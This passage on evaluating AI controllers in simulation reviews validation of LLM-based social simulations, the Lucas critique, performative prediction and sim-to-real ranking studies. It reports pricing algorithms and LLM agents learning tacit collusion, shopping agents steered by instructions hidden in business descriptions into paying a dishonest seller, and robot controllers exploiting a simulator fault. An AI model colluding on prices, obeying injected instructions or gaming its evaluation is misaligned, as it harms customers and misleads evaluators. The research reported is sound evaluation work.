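Conventional actors in a simulator do only what their rules allow. Since 2023, many researchers have replaced the rules with language models. They give each simulated person a written character description, usually with a store of memories and a planning routine, and the language model produces what the person says and does next.

Language-model actors are attractive for testing an objective because many harms depend on how people react, and no modeller can write down every reaction in advance. A simulated driver programmed to follow the car ahead will never come to oppose ramp meters, as many drivers in Minnesota did. Larooij and Törnberg, who are mostly critical, see the main promise of language-model actors in simulating such reactions. People recognise the patterns they create together, name them, turn them into institutions and respond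 to those institutions, which conventional simulated actors rarely do.

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviews the arguments for and against using LLMs as simulated actors. The claimed advantages are that they can handle natural language, behave flexibly and reason somewhat like humans. The concerns are that they have social and cognitive biases, are hard to validate or explain, and behave too much alike. The lack of variety may be the most serious problem for safety tests. If all 10,000 simulated drivers respond sensibly to a closed ramp, the test will miss the few real drivers who would reverse down it.

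Larooij and Törnberg searched a large publication database in March 2025 and analysed 35 papers in which several language-model actors interact to represent people. In 15, all the validation was subjective, such as asking whether the behaviour looked believable. In another seven, the main evidence was entirely subjective. The judges were sometimes the researchers themselves, and sometimes paid online workers or another language model. None of the 35 papers included the sensitivity analysis that Larooij and Törnberg consider necessary, and most relied on a single run.

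A single run is weak evidence about any system with randomness. If a controller causes gridlock in one run out of five, there is an 80 per cent chance that a single run will not show it. It takes 14 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

In the papers with better data, researchers often measured the wrong thing. Researchers usually simulate a social network to learn how changing its design or algorithms would affect people, but many checked whether the simulated posts resembled real posts in style. When and how users respond to each other matters far more than style, unless the algorithm reacts to style. In one simulation of Reddit, early likes attracted more likes, as they do among people, but the effect was stronger than in the human data, so a recommendation system tested there would seem more able to start a craze than it really is.

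A pattern that seems to emerge from the simulation may also come from the language model's training text, which describes a great many social experiments and historical events. In one epidemic simulation from 2023, the actors chose to stay at home or go into quarantine, and the researchers argued that this resembled behaviour during COVID-19. The actors may have responded to the risk of infection as people do, or the model may have reproduced what people did in the thousands of descriptions of 2020 it was trained on. Either process would give the same result for a familiar lockdown, but the results may differ for an unfamiliar policy, which an AI controller may well produce. Language models are also more likely to behave erratically under unfamiliar policies.

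*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), the published version of the review, proposes a minimum standard for validation. Validation must address the mechanism or outcome that the model is meant to inform, using data from real people or benchmarks from experiments registered in advance. The results must also hold over several runs, with some checks on the most important settings where possible.

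Some of the reviewed work comes close to parts of this. One team gave each simulated shopper part of a real Amazon customer's purchase history, withheld the rest, and checked whether the shopper bought the withheld items. Others have had language models play the Trust Game or the Ultimatum Game, in which players decide how much money to share, and compared the results with earlier experiments on people. The shopping test is more persuasive because the games are famous, so the models' training data almost certainly includes descriptions of them.

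A transport department could copy the shopping test. It would give the language-model drivers descriptions of real drivers' trips in the months before a change to the ramp meters, let them decide how to travel afterwards, and compare their choices with what the real drivers did. The records should be unpublished, or newer than the model's training data, so that the model can't have seen the outcome. If the simulated drivers switch to side streets about as often as the real ones did, the department has some reason to trust their response to the next change. It would have much less reason to trust their reaction to cars that stand still on a slip road for no visible reason.

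Larooij and Törnberg say that simulations with language-model actors need orders of magnitude more computing than conventional agent-based models. Reinforcement learning involves millions of interactions, so training a controller inside such a simulation would often take too much computing. Teams can reduce the load by training the controller with rule-based actors, then running the finished controller a few dozen times in a second simulator with language-model actors. They can reduce it further by using language models only for the actors whose decisions matter most, as one of the reviewed simulations did.

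The review is limited because only one person classified the papers and the search ended in March 2025, when many of the simulations were early demonstrations. Larooij and Törnberg don't claim that validation is impossible, but the simulators they reviewed offer little support for a claim that a controller is safe. These simulators are better suited to finding possible harms that the evaluators had not thought of, because a possible harm can be worth checking even if the simulated actor that revealed it is unrealistic.

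### How much evidence a decision needs

Fully validating every simulator for every purpose would take more effort than most decisions justify. *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* recommends that the rigour of a model's specification, coding and testing be proportional to how critical the model is to the decision. How critical it is depends largely on how much of the case for the decision comes from the simulator and how much harm would follow if the simulator were wrong. The table applies this principle to three decisions.

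| Decision | Other support for it | Harm if the simulator is wrong | Reasonable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject average speed as an objective | Engineers can check the parked cars by ordinary reasoning | Some wasted design work | Verified code for a merge, and a clock for each car |
| Choose between two ramp controllers that resemble the present one | Years of experience with similar settings | Longer journeys until somebody notices | The model reproduces the effect of past changes, and the ranking holds across the plausible inputs |
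| Let a controller set the stage of a lockdown | Very little | Deaths and lasting economic damage | All of the above, plus rival models, epidemics that played no part in fitting, and separate results for the worst cases |

The evidence in the last row may be unobtainable for now. A health department that can't assemble it can reduce the simulator's role, for example by limiting the controller to advising officials who also have other sources of information. This lowers the standard of proof only if the officials actually use those sources and sometimes overrule the controller.

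A simulator used for a new purpose needs new evidence that it is good enough, even if its code hasn't changed. *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* makes this point about CovidSim, which was first used to plan for pandemic influenza. Its users needed to justify the model, and each of its original parameters, for a different virus. The paper links ad hoc reuse and modification to catastrophic accidents in other fields, citing the Boeing 737 Max crashes as a recent example. Similarly, a city that bought a traffic model to plan roadworks needs new evidence for the model if it decides to train a controller in it.

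The remedy proposed there is an assurance case, a written argument that a system is fit for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Buyers may have to insist on one, because the National Academies found a lack of standards for reporting verification, validation and uncertainty in this kind of modelling. For a merging controller, the argument would have to claim, for example, that simulated drivers respond to a longer wait as real drivers do. Readers can then ask which measurement supports that claim, how old it is, and whether the drivers measured had ever met a controller like this one.

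## Behaviour the simulator leaves out: adaptation and emergence

Once an AI traffic controller is in use, drivers soon learn what it does, and some change their route or departure time. A simulator can show the consequences only if its drivers can make these changes and have a reason to. Other emergent behaviour also appears only if the model includes the mechanisms that produce it. For example, no traffic jam can form in a model that gives every road a fixed speed.

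Comparing a model with past records can easily miss that the model leaves out how people adapt. A model in which nobody changes route can match ten years of traffic counts if nothing in those years gave drivers a reason to change route.

### Rerouting drivers and the Lucas critique

Suppose 2,500 drivers an hour cross a city. They can use a ring road, which takes 20 minutes however busy it is, or a main road, which takes 16 minutes plus one minute for every 250 cars on it. At first 1,000 of them use the main road, so both routes take 20 minutes and nobody gains by switching. A controller then gives the main road more green time, which cuts the main-road journey by two minutes. The green time comes from a cross street, where 400 drivers an hour now wait two minutes longer.

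| | Cars on the main road | Journey on the main road | Total time per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1,000 | 20 minutes | |
| Simulated, with fixed routes | 1,000 | 18 minutes | 1,200 minutes saved |
| With drivers who switch freely | 1,500 | 20 minutes | 800 minutes lost |

With fixed routes, drivers on the main road save 2,000 minutes and those on the cross street lose 800. But when drivers can switch, they move from the ring road to the main road until the main road takes 20 minutes again. The saving disappears, and drivers on the cross street still lose 800 minutes. This full reversal is an extreme case, because real drivers switch less freely and a real ring road would speed up as it emptied.

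Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, made the general argument about economic models. Economists of the time described the economy with an equation of the form

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

where $y$ is the state of the economy, $x$ the government's policy and $\varepsilon$ a random shock. They estimated $\theta$ from past data. It contains numbers such as the share of extra income that households spend. To compare two policies, they simulated both with the same $\theta$.

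Lucas objected that $\theta$ describes decisions people made under the old policy. People decide partly by what they expect to happen, and a new policy gives them reason to expect something else. He therefore replaced $\theta$ with $\theta(\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ describes the rule that the government follows. In the traffic example, the number of cars on the main road likewise depends on the signals, so the count of 1,000 was accurate only under the old ones.

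His examples include the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. Suppose sellers produce more when the price of their own goods rises relative to other prices, but cannot immediately distinguish such a rise from general inflation. Then

$$\text{output above trend} = b \times (\text{actual inflation} - \text{expected inflation})$$

Suppose $b$ is 0.5 and sellers expect inflation of 2 per cent. A year with 4 per cent inflation then raises output by 1 per cent, but the gain lasts only until sellers expect 4 per cent. An economist who fits a line through many years in which sellers expected 2 per cent will wrongly conclude that permanent inflation of 4 per cent would keep output 1 per cent higher. Even $b$ depends on policy, because sellers attribute more of any price rise to inflation, and respond less, when the general price level is erratic.

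Lucas accepted that the models of his day forecast well a few months ahead. He attributed this partly to frequent refitting, which lets a model follow changes in behaviour after they have begun but not predict them. Accurate short-term forecasts were therefore no evidence that the policy simulations were right. A digital twin that takes in new data every day can forecast well for the same reason.

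A city also cannot rely on people to adapt slowly. Lucas gives the example of a tax surcharge that the government announces as temporary. Households know it will end, so the relation between their income and spending changes at once.

He did think economists could predict responses to some policies. If a government follows a rule that people know and understand, data from earlier rules may show how behaviour varies with the rule. But if policy changes without any announced pattern, people work out the new policy gradually, and their reactions are much harder to forecast. This is a problem for a controller built from a large neural network, because the city may be unable to describe the controller's rule to drivers.

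### Performative prediction

Computer scientists study a closely related problem called performative prediction, in which a prediction changes what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a shift in the data caused by deploying the model.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) draws a cycle in which developers optimise a model on existing data, people respond to it, and the developers retrain it on the resulting data. Some predictions come true because people believe them, but *Performative Prediction* (2023) notes that traffic predictions can be self-negating. For example, if an app shows everybody that a road is empty, drivers go there and fill it.

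Suppose the controller in the ring-road city cuts the main-road journey by one minute for every 500 cars it forecasts there. It first forecasts 1,000 cars and cuts two minutes, but 1,500 cars come. After retraining, it forecasts 1,500 and cuts three minutes, and 1,750 come. After the next retraining, 1,875 come. The forecast error halves each time, until the controller forecasts 2,000 cars, cuts four minutes, and exactly 2,000 come. By then the main road takes 20 minutes, as it did at the start, and drivers on the cross street together lose 1,600 minutes an hour.

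In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence the data, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. A controller's forecasts can therefore be right after deployment even though its objective is wrong, and monitoring only the forecasts may not reveal the error.

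### Letting the simulated actors learn

The obvious remedy is to give the simulated actors their own goals and let them adapt to the controller. Suppose a controller sets a single income tax rate to raise as much revenue as possible. If simulated workers always work the same hours, the best rate is 100 per cent. If each percentage point of tax reduces their hours by 1 per cent of what they would work untaxed, revenue is proportional to $t(1-t)$, where $t$ is the rate, and the best rate is 50 per cent.

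*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) cites the AI Economist, by Zheng and colleagues, as an example of a simulation that optimises taxes with many agents. In any such model, workers can respond to a tax only in ways the modellers have made possible. They can work less if the model lets them choose their hours, but they cannot hide income, move abroad or campaign for a different tax unless the simulator includes those options.

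### Pricing algorithms that learned not to compete

Adaptive actors can still produce harms that nobody programmed. The most thoroughly examined case is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), which simulated two firms with similar products. Each firm used a simple learning algorithm to set its price, with the firm's own profit as the algorithm's reward. The algorithms started with no knowledge of the market and could not communicate.

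The method, Q-learning, keeps a table of values $Q(s,a)$. Here $s$ is the situation, meaning the prices both firms charged in the previous period, and $a$ is the price to charge next. After each period the algorithm updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the profit just earned, $s'$ the new situation, $\alpha$ the speed of learning and $\delta$ the discount factor, set at 0.95. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations and 3,375 entries. The algorithm chooses prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the one with the highest value.

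Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome as

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per firm, $\pi^N$ the profit under ordinary competition and $\pi^M$ the profit if the firms acted as a monopoly. Zero means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. Across a wide grid of learning settings, the algorithms ended up between 0.7 and 0.9.

High prices alone don't prove that the algorithms had learned to cooperate, because they might have failed to find a profitable price cut. To test this, the researchers took trained pairs and forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and both then returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the forced cut reduced the overall profit of the firm that made it.

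They also removed the conditions that make such retaliation worthwhile. Algorithms with no memory of past prices made only modest extra profits. With a discount factor of 0.35, which makes future losses matter little, $\Delta$ fell to 0.16, and the coarse list of prices could account for 0.12 of that. An evaluator who sees a surprising pattern in any simulation can run the same two checks, first disturbing the pattern to see how the actors respond, then removing its supposed cause to see whether it disappears.

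Each firm's algorithm in this market had the objective the firm wanted and did well on it. The harm to customers depended on a rival that could respond. If a firm had tested its algorithm against a competitor with fixed prices, it would have seen neither retaliation nor a cartel.

### Speed, realism and German petrol stations

The algorithms learned slowly, needing an average of 850,000 periods to settle in the middle of the grid, or about eight years if a period lasts five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before that, and that firms could train their algorithms in simulation before using them. They tested the second idea by pairing trained algorithms with new partners. The extra profit dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent of the possible gain, so most of what the algorithms had learned applied only to their old partner. But the algorithms adapted to the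 new partner in less than a tenth of the original time.

The model's realism is harder to defend. Some cooperation survived all of the many complications the researchers tried. $\Delta$ was 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four, and it fell below 0.6 when a competitor entered and left at random. However, they tried these changes separately, and they describe the model as highly stylised.

Simulated prices also depend on which learning algorithms the sellers use. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, summarises a dispute over whether such prices reflect coordination or too little exploration. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, ran seven standard learning algorithms against each other in a market with identical products, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. After 10 million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings had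 settled near the competitive price. A regulator who simulated only one kind of seller could therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk of uncompetitive prices.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studies a real market, petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't, which would distort a simple comparison. To reduce this distortion, the researchers used adoption decisions by the companies' headquarters to estimate the software's effect.

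According to Assad and colleagues' manuscript of December 2020, margins rose only at stations with local competitors, and in two-station markets only if both stations adopted the software. Assad and colleagues had put that two-station rise at 28 per cent in an earlier working paper. If the software had only predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. One would expect this pattern from the simulations, and it is the best outside support they have. But the evidence is about prices and inferred adoption, so it can't establish that the software had learned to retaliate as the simulated algorithms did.

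### Language models as sellers

Sellers built on language models learn much faster. Lee recounts that Fish and colleagues placed GPT-4 agents in the market Calvano and colleagues had used and told them to maximise long-run profit. Within 300 periods the agents reached prices well above the competitive level, and seemingly harmless changes in the wording of the instructions affected the size of the gap. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports tacit collusion with a small open model of 7 billion parameters, in experiments where the agents started out believing that prices should be near the competitive level.

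These agents also write down plans, which researchers can test in ways that are impossible with a human sales manager. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes how Fish and colleagues reset agents to an earlier point and altered their written reasoning to see whether prices would change.

Lee ran four inexpensive models from different companies in a market with four firms. Each run lasted 200 periods. The table gives the results when all four firms used the same model.

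| Model used by all four firms | Share of the possible monopoly gain |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | None |

In the last result, GPT-5 nano's prices drifted above even the monopoly level, so the firms lost customers. The result therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5 nano competed. A test that measured only profit would not have shown that customers paid the highest prices of all.

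Bichler and colleagues found that the outcome also depends on how the seller connects the model to the market. Agents that saw every past price, including their rival's, and set a new price each period kept prices high even when the products were identical. Agents that saw a summary of their own results and updated their pricing every 25 periods moved their prices towards the competitive level. When the researchers changed one feature at a time, hiding the rival's price and summarising the history made the most difference. They ran each variant only five times and the runs varied widely, so the size of these effects is uncertain. Still, testing only the model and its instructions would miss features that can determine the outcome, and a seller could change those features after the test without changing the model.

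The speed objection is therefore much weaker than it was in 2020. The realism objection remains, because most of these experiments use the same few demand formulas, with constant costs and no new competitors.

### Shopping agents and simulated social networks

Bansal and colleagues built a broader market at Microsoft, in which language models act for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent searches for a restaurant or contractor, asks questions, receives offers and pays. Its score is

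$$U = V \times F - P$$

where $P$ is the price and $F$ is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. $V$ is twice the usual price of the items. For a meal that usually costs \$10, the right order at \$9 scores 11, while the wrong order at \$7 scores −7.

The agents did reasonably well when the search engine gave them the three best matches, but worse when it gave them more choice. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100 in the restaurant market, the total customer score fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

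The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. Depending on the model and the market, they chose the first of three offers in 60 to 100 per cent of cases and hardly ever chose the third. Some businesses in the experiments put false claims or disguised instructions in their descriptions. These had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the disguised instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller models to send all payments to the dishonest business.

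Bansal and colleagues expect the preference for first offers to start a race for speed, in which businesses invest in fast replies instead of better products. This is a plausible inference from the bias their simulation shows, but the race itself doesn't appear in the simulation because its businesses cannot learn or invest. All the customers and businesses are synthetic, and the researchers compare the agents with calculated benchmarks such as the best possible purchase, so it is unclear how often these failures would occur in a real market. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

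Simulated social networks raise the same issue when researchers use them to test ranking rules. If a rule promotes posts that attract many replies, authors on a real network would notice and write more provocative posts. Simulated authors can do so only if the simulation shows them which posts the rule promotes and gives them a reason to seek promotion. When compared with people, such simulations have only partly matched human behaviour. The Reddit simulation mentioned earlier, for example, reproduced the influence of early likes but exaggerated it.

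### Controllers tested alone and used together

Controllers that each pass a test alone can still cause harm together. Suppose a company tests a controller that charges an electric car at the cheapest hour of the night. One car has no visible effect on the grid, so the test finds no problem. If 100,000 cars use the same controller, each drawing 7 kilowatts, they may all start at two in the morning and add 700 megawatts at once. The company has to simulate as many copies as it expects to sell, along with the competing products that will respond to the same prices.

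When the controllers differ, even the direction of the effect is hard to guess. Claude and Gemini both kept prices high in Lee's uniform markets, but they had opposite effects in mixed ones. Prices were higher than the models' results in uniform markets would suggest when Gemini was included, because it opened high and stayed high, and lower when Claude was included, because it opened lower and followed its rivals down. Two firms using GPT-5 nano were enough to stop any market from settling.

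Variety among agents is therefore not a dependable safeguard. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that differences between agents, such as how patient they are, weaken cooperation on prices. Differences in model size alone did not weaken it, and could even strengthen it when the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. In Lee's experiments, mixed markets as a group did not differ significantly from uniform ones. Only the market with four different models was clearly more competitive than the average uniform market.

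It can also be hard to identify which controller needs correcting. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini pulled prices up but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which priced slightly below it. Looking for the cause among the most profitable firms would therefore have led an investigator to the wrong controller.

Even a simple, predictable rule can become part of such a pattern. Bichler and colleagues paired a language model with a rule that raises its price one step after a period with a sale and lowers it one step after a period without one. From the third period on, the language model charged the same price as the rule. Because they then shared the customers, the rule made a sale every period and kept raising its price, and the language model followed. Both reached the highest permitted price in period 21. This was a single run, but each step follows directly from the rule.

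Nobody can test every combination. If it doesn't matter which firm has which model, four models can fill four firms in 35 ways, and Lee tested 11 of them. Ten models could fill the four firms in 715 ways. Each model also has many possible instructions and data feeds, and any vendor may release an update. Evaluators can prioritise the combinations that exist now and those that a likely purchase would create.

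They also need access to controllers that belong to other companies. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could demand firms' pricing algorithms and test them in a replica of the industry. A transport or energy regulator could do the same with sealed copies of controllers, so that companies wouldn't have to show each other their code. The results would apply only to the controllers tested, so the tests would need repeating when one of them changed.

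### Looking for the missing behaviour

Adaptive actors are most useful when modellers know what options people have but not which they will choose. For example, drivers can take another road, and a simulated driver that learns will find out whether doing so is worthwhile. Modellers should try several kinds of learner, because the pricing experiments show that results can depend heavily on the algorithm. If only one kind produces an alarming result, they can ask whether real people or companies behave like it. Even if none of the learners causes trouble, the test covers only the options they were given.

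Adversarial actors look for ways to cause harm. Instead of rewarding a simulated driver for a short journey, evaluators can reward it for delaying everybody else, or for getting ahead by making others worse off. It might learn to creep back and forth over a road sensor so that the controller mistakes it for a queue and turns the light green. The dishonest restaurants in the shopping experiment played a similar role, although Bansal and colleagues wrote their tricks by hand. Such tests can uncover a weakness that few ordinary users would find, but they don't show how many people would exploit it. They are also limited to what the simulator allows, so if the simulated sensor cannot make mistakes, no driver can learn to fool it.

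Evaluators have to look outside the simulator to find options it leaves out. They can list everyone the controller affects, including people who never use the system, and ask what each could gain by acting differently. Delivery companies, bus drivers and residents of side streets will think of responses that a modeller would not. Records of how drivers responded to earlier changes, such as a bridge closure or a toll increase, also help.

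A rough calculation often shows whether a suggested response could change the verdict, so there is no need to model every suggestion in detail. In the ring-road example, the controller saves time overall if fewer than about 350 drivers an hour switch to the main road, and wastes time if more do. Without a full theory of route choice, the city can check whether past improvements of a similar size drew more drivers than that. If the records are too uncertain to settle this, the city at least knows which quantity its approval depends on.

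This kind of search works only for responses that somebody thinks of. A traffic model of Minnesota could have represented every car and ramp in the state and still left out the possibility that drivers' complaints would get the ramp meters switched off.

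## From a clean simulation to live operation

Some flawed objectives will produce clean results however carefully evaluators search for missing behaviour. How much a clean result should reassure a city depends on how common flawed objectives are and what proportion of them the test can catch.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose evaluators test 1,000 written objectives, of which 200 are flawed. The test catches 70 per cent of the flawed ones and passes 90 per cent of the sound ones. It therefore passes 60 flawed objectives and 720 sound ones, so about 8 per cent of those that pass are flawed. In general, if a share $p$ of objectives is flawed, and the test catches a share $d$ of the flawed ones and passes a share $s$ of the sound ones, then

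$$P(\text{flawed}\mid\text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)s}$$

Now suppose half of the flawed objectives harm something the simulator does not represent, such as the queue on a slip road it omits. The test cannot catch these, so it catches only 35 per cent of all flawed objectives, and about 15 per cent of the objectives that pass are flawed.

| Test | Flawed objectives among those that pass | Share |
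|---|---|---|
| Simulator represents everything, test catches 70% of flaws | 60 of 780 | 8% |
| Simulator misses half of the flaws, test catches 70% of the rest | 130 of 850 | 15% |
| Same simulator, and the objective passes two independent tests | 109 of 757 | 14% |
| Same simulator, but the test catches all of the rest | 100 of 820 | 12% |
| Simulator misses a quarter of the flaws, test catches 70% of the rest | 95 of 815 | 12% |

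A second clean test in the same simulator adds very little, because it misses the same hidden flaws again. Even a perfect test helps only about as much as halving the share of flaws that the simulator leaves out. All these numbers are invented, and no city knows its real figures. The chance of a remaining flaw also depends a great deal on the share of objectives that were flawed before testing. If that share were half, a clean result from the test in the second row would still leave a 42 per cent chance of a flaw.

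Developers may offer thousands of clean runs as stronger evidence. If a controller fails in a share $q$ of runs, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-q)^n$. This chance drops to 5 per cent when $q$ is about $3/n$, which is known as the rule of three. After 3,000 clean runs, evaluators can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the controller fails in fewer than about 1 run in 1,000. If each run covers one weekday morning, that limit is equivalent to one failure in about four years.

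The limit of 1 in 1,000 holds only for the mornings that the simulator generates. Suppose one real morning in 100 is icy, the simulator has no ice, and the controller fails whenever there is ice. The real failure rate is then 1 in 100, ten times the limit. The runs also have to be independent. If all 3,000 reuse the same 30 recorded days of traffic, they provide little more evidence about unusual traffic than 30 runs would, and the limit for 30 runs is about 1 in 10.

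### Scores and rankings

Researchers measure the sim-to-real gap by running the same controllers in the simulator and in the real system and comparing the results. The simplest measure is the difference between each controller's two scores. For choosing an objective, however, it matters more that the simulator ranks the controllers correctly, which it can do even when every score is wrong. A city deciding between average speed and journey time as its objective can train a controller on each, and then needs to know which controller gives people shorter journeys.

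Researchers use several measures of agreement. The Pearson correlation shows how closely the simulated and real scores follow a straight line, from −1 to 1. The Spearman correlation does the same for the rankings. A third measure, the mean maximum rank violation, shows how much a wrong ranking could cost. As *SimFoundry* (2026) defines it, one finds, for each controller, all the others that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, and takes the largest difference in real score among them. With $x_i$ as the real score of controller $i$ and $n$ controllers,

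$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{j\,\in\,W_i}\,|x_i-x_j|$$

where $W_i$ is the set of controllers in the wrong order relative to $i$. A controller with no such errors counts as zero.

| Controller | Real score | Simulated score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 |
| B | 75 | 78 |
| C | 30 | 35 |
| D | 20 | 22 |

In this invented example, the Pearson correlation is 0.98 and the Spearman correlation is 0.8, yet the simulator ranks the wrong controller first. The rank violation is only 2.5 points because A and B are nearly equally good. A correlation can be high simply because the list contains some very bad controllers that any simulator would rank low.

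To test an objective, evaluators should calculate these figures for every independent measure, because a traffic model may rank controllers accurately by average speed but poorly by waiting time.

### Nine controllers in a room full of boxes

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) compared nine navigation controllers in simulation and on a real robot. The robot, a small wheeled LoCoBot, had to drive between fixed points in a 6.5 by 10 metre room without getting stuck on cardboard boxes. The researchers arranged the boxes in three layouts, scanned each layout with a 3D camera, and loaded the scans into Habitat, a simulator for indoor robots. Each controller made 45 runs in the room and 45 in the simulator, with the same starting points and goals. The real runs took about 40 hours and the simulated ones less than a minute.

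The initial simulator settings were nearly the same as those of a public competition held in 2019. Almost every controller reached its goal in nearly all of its simulated runs, so simulated success rates were little use for ranking the controllers. Real success rates varied widely, and their correlation with the simulated rates was only 0.18. On a second measure, which also rewards short paths, the correlation was 0.60, and the simulator ranked 9 of the 36 possible pairs of controllers in the wrong order.

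Part of the problem was a simulator fault that the controllers had learned to exploit. The simulated robot slid along any wall it hit, whereas the real robot, LoCoBot, stops when its bumper touches something. Habitat measured the straight line between the simulated robot's positions before and after each step, and that line could pass through the wall, so the controllers got credit for paths shorter than any real robot could take. The objective was sound, since people did want the robot to reach its goal by a short route.

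The researchers then tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination, with no sliding and no random error, raised the correlation to 0.84 for success and 0.88 for short paths, and cut the number of wrongly ordered pairs to five.

These figures are probably too favourable, because the researchers chose the settings using the same real runs they then used to report the correlation. This is the optimiser's curse again, although with only 22 options the effect may be modest. The correlation of 0.84 is also imprecise because it comes from only nine controllers. By the usual approximation, the true value could lie between about 0.4 and 0.97. A fairer check would test new controllers in a new room.

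Surprisingly, the three controllers trained with sliding did better on the real robot than the six trained without it, averaging 0.61 versus 0.55 on the short-path measure. The groups also differed in other ways, including the amount of random error in their training, so this doesn't show that learning to slide is harmless. But it suggests that the fault did more damage to the evaluation than to the controllers. Repairing a simulator before the final test can therefore be worthwhile even if it is too late to retrain.

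### Later studies of simulated rankings

Most of the later studies concern robot arms, and their simulations range from highly predictive of real performance to misleading. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) reports a correlation of −0.475 between performance on a general simulated benchmark and performance on real robots, so controllers that did better in the benchmark tended to do worse in reality. When the researchers built simulations that mirrored their real experiments, the correlation was 0.895.

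Two studies report similarly high correlations between simulated and real results. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compares simulated results for picking up objects with 752 real attempts and finds a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a Spearman correlation of 0.98. For opening and closing things, where there were fewer real attempts, the correlations were positive but less certain. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 for four types of controller on three tasks, but it pools results from several levels of difficulty. A hard level tends to lower scores in both simulation and reality, which raises the correlation even if the simulator can't distinguish between two similar controllers.

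*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) reports less encouraging results. It compares three simulators on the same five controllers, which all turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. The researchers set up nine tasks in each simulator and on a real robot, then changed the lighting or image quality, moved the objects, reworded the instructions or introduced unfamiliar objects. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the simulated and real rankings.

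| Simulator | Appearance | Layout | Wording | Unfamiliar objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Not available | 0.40 |
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

VLA-Arena ranked the controllers perfectly when the wording changed but no better than chance when the appearance changed. A simulator that is reliable under one kind of change may therefore be unreliable under another. With only five controllers, a simulator that ordered them at random would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more on any one column about 12 per cent of the time. The real rankings are uncertain too, because each controller had only five real runs per task and type of change. Over nine tasks that is 45 runs, which leaves a standard error of about 7 percentage points on a success rate near 50 per cent.

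In one experiment, researchers replaced a banana in the REALM simulator with corn, a courgette, a hot dog, a carrot or a cucumber. The controllers' success rates changed, but their ranking stayed the same with every replacement.

They also checked whether controllers failed in the simulators for the same reasons as on the real robot. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by changes of layout. REALM reproduced this pattern, but in VLA-Arena layout changes hurt performance by far the most. This check is especially useful for testing objectives. If a traffic model shows problems at the merge when the real problems are on the side streets, designers will add the wrong terms to the reward, even if the controller that does best in the model also does best on the road.

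Training the controllers a little more in REALM before the test raised the average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875, because it removed difficulties caused only by the simulator's unfamiliar look. The researchers warn that too much of it makes controllers repeat fixed movements and hides how they would cope with something new. In all these studies, success at the task is already what people want, so none of them shows whether a simulator can rank controllers by a harm that the written objective leaves out.

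### One hundred cars near Nashville

In November 2022, a group of universities and carmakers put 100 partly automated cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this large traffic control trial. The goal was to smooth out stop-and-go waves, which waste fuel and arise when one driver brakes a little, the next brakes harder, and so on down the road.

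A central planner sent each car a target speed. On 97 of the cars, a neural network then adjusted the ordinary adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed or a set distance from the car ahead. The researchers had trained the network by reinforcement learning, with a reward that penalized hard acceleration, fuel use, departures from the target speed, and gaps that were too short or too long.

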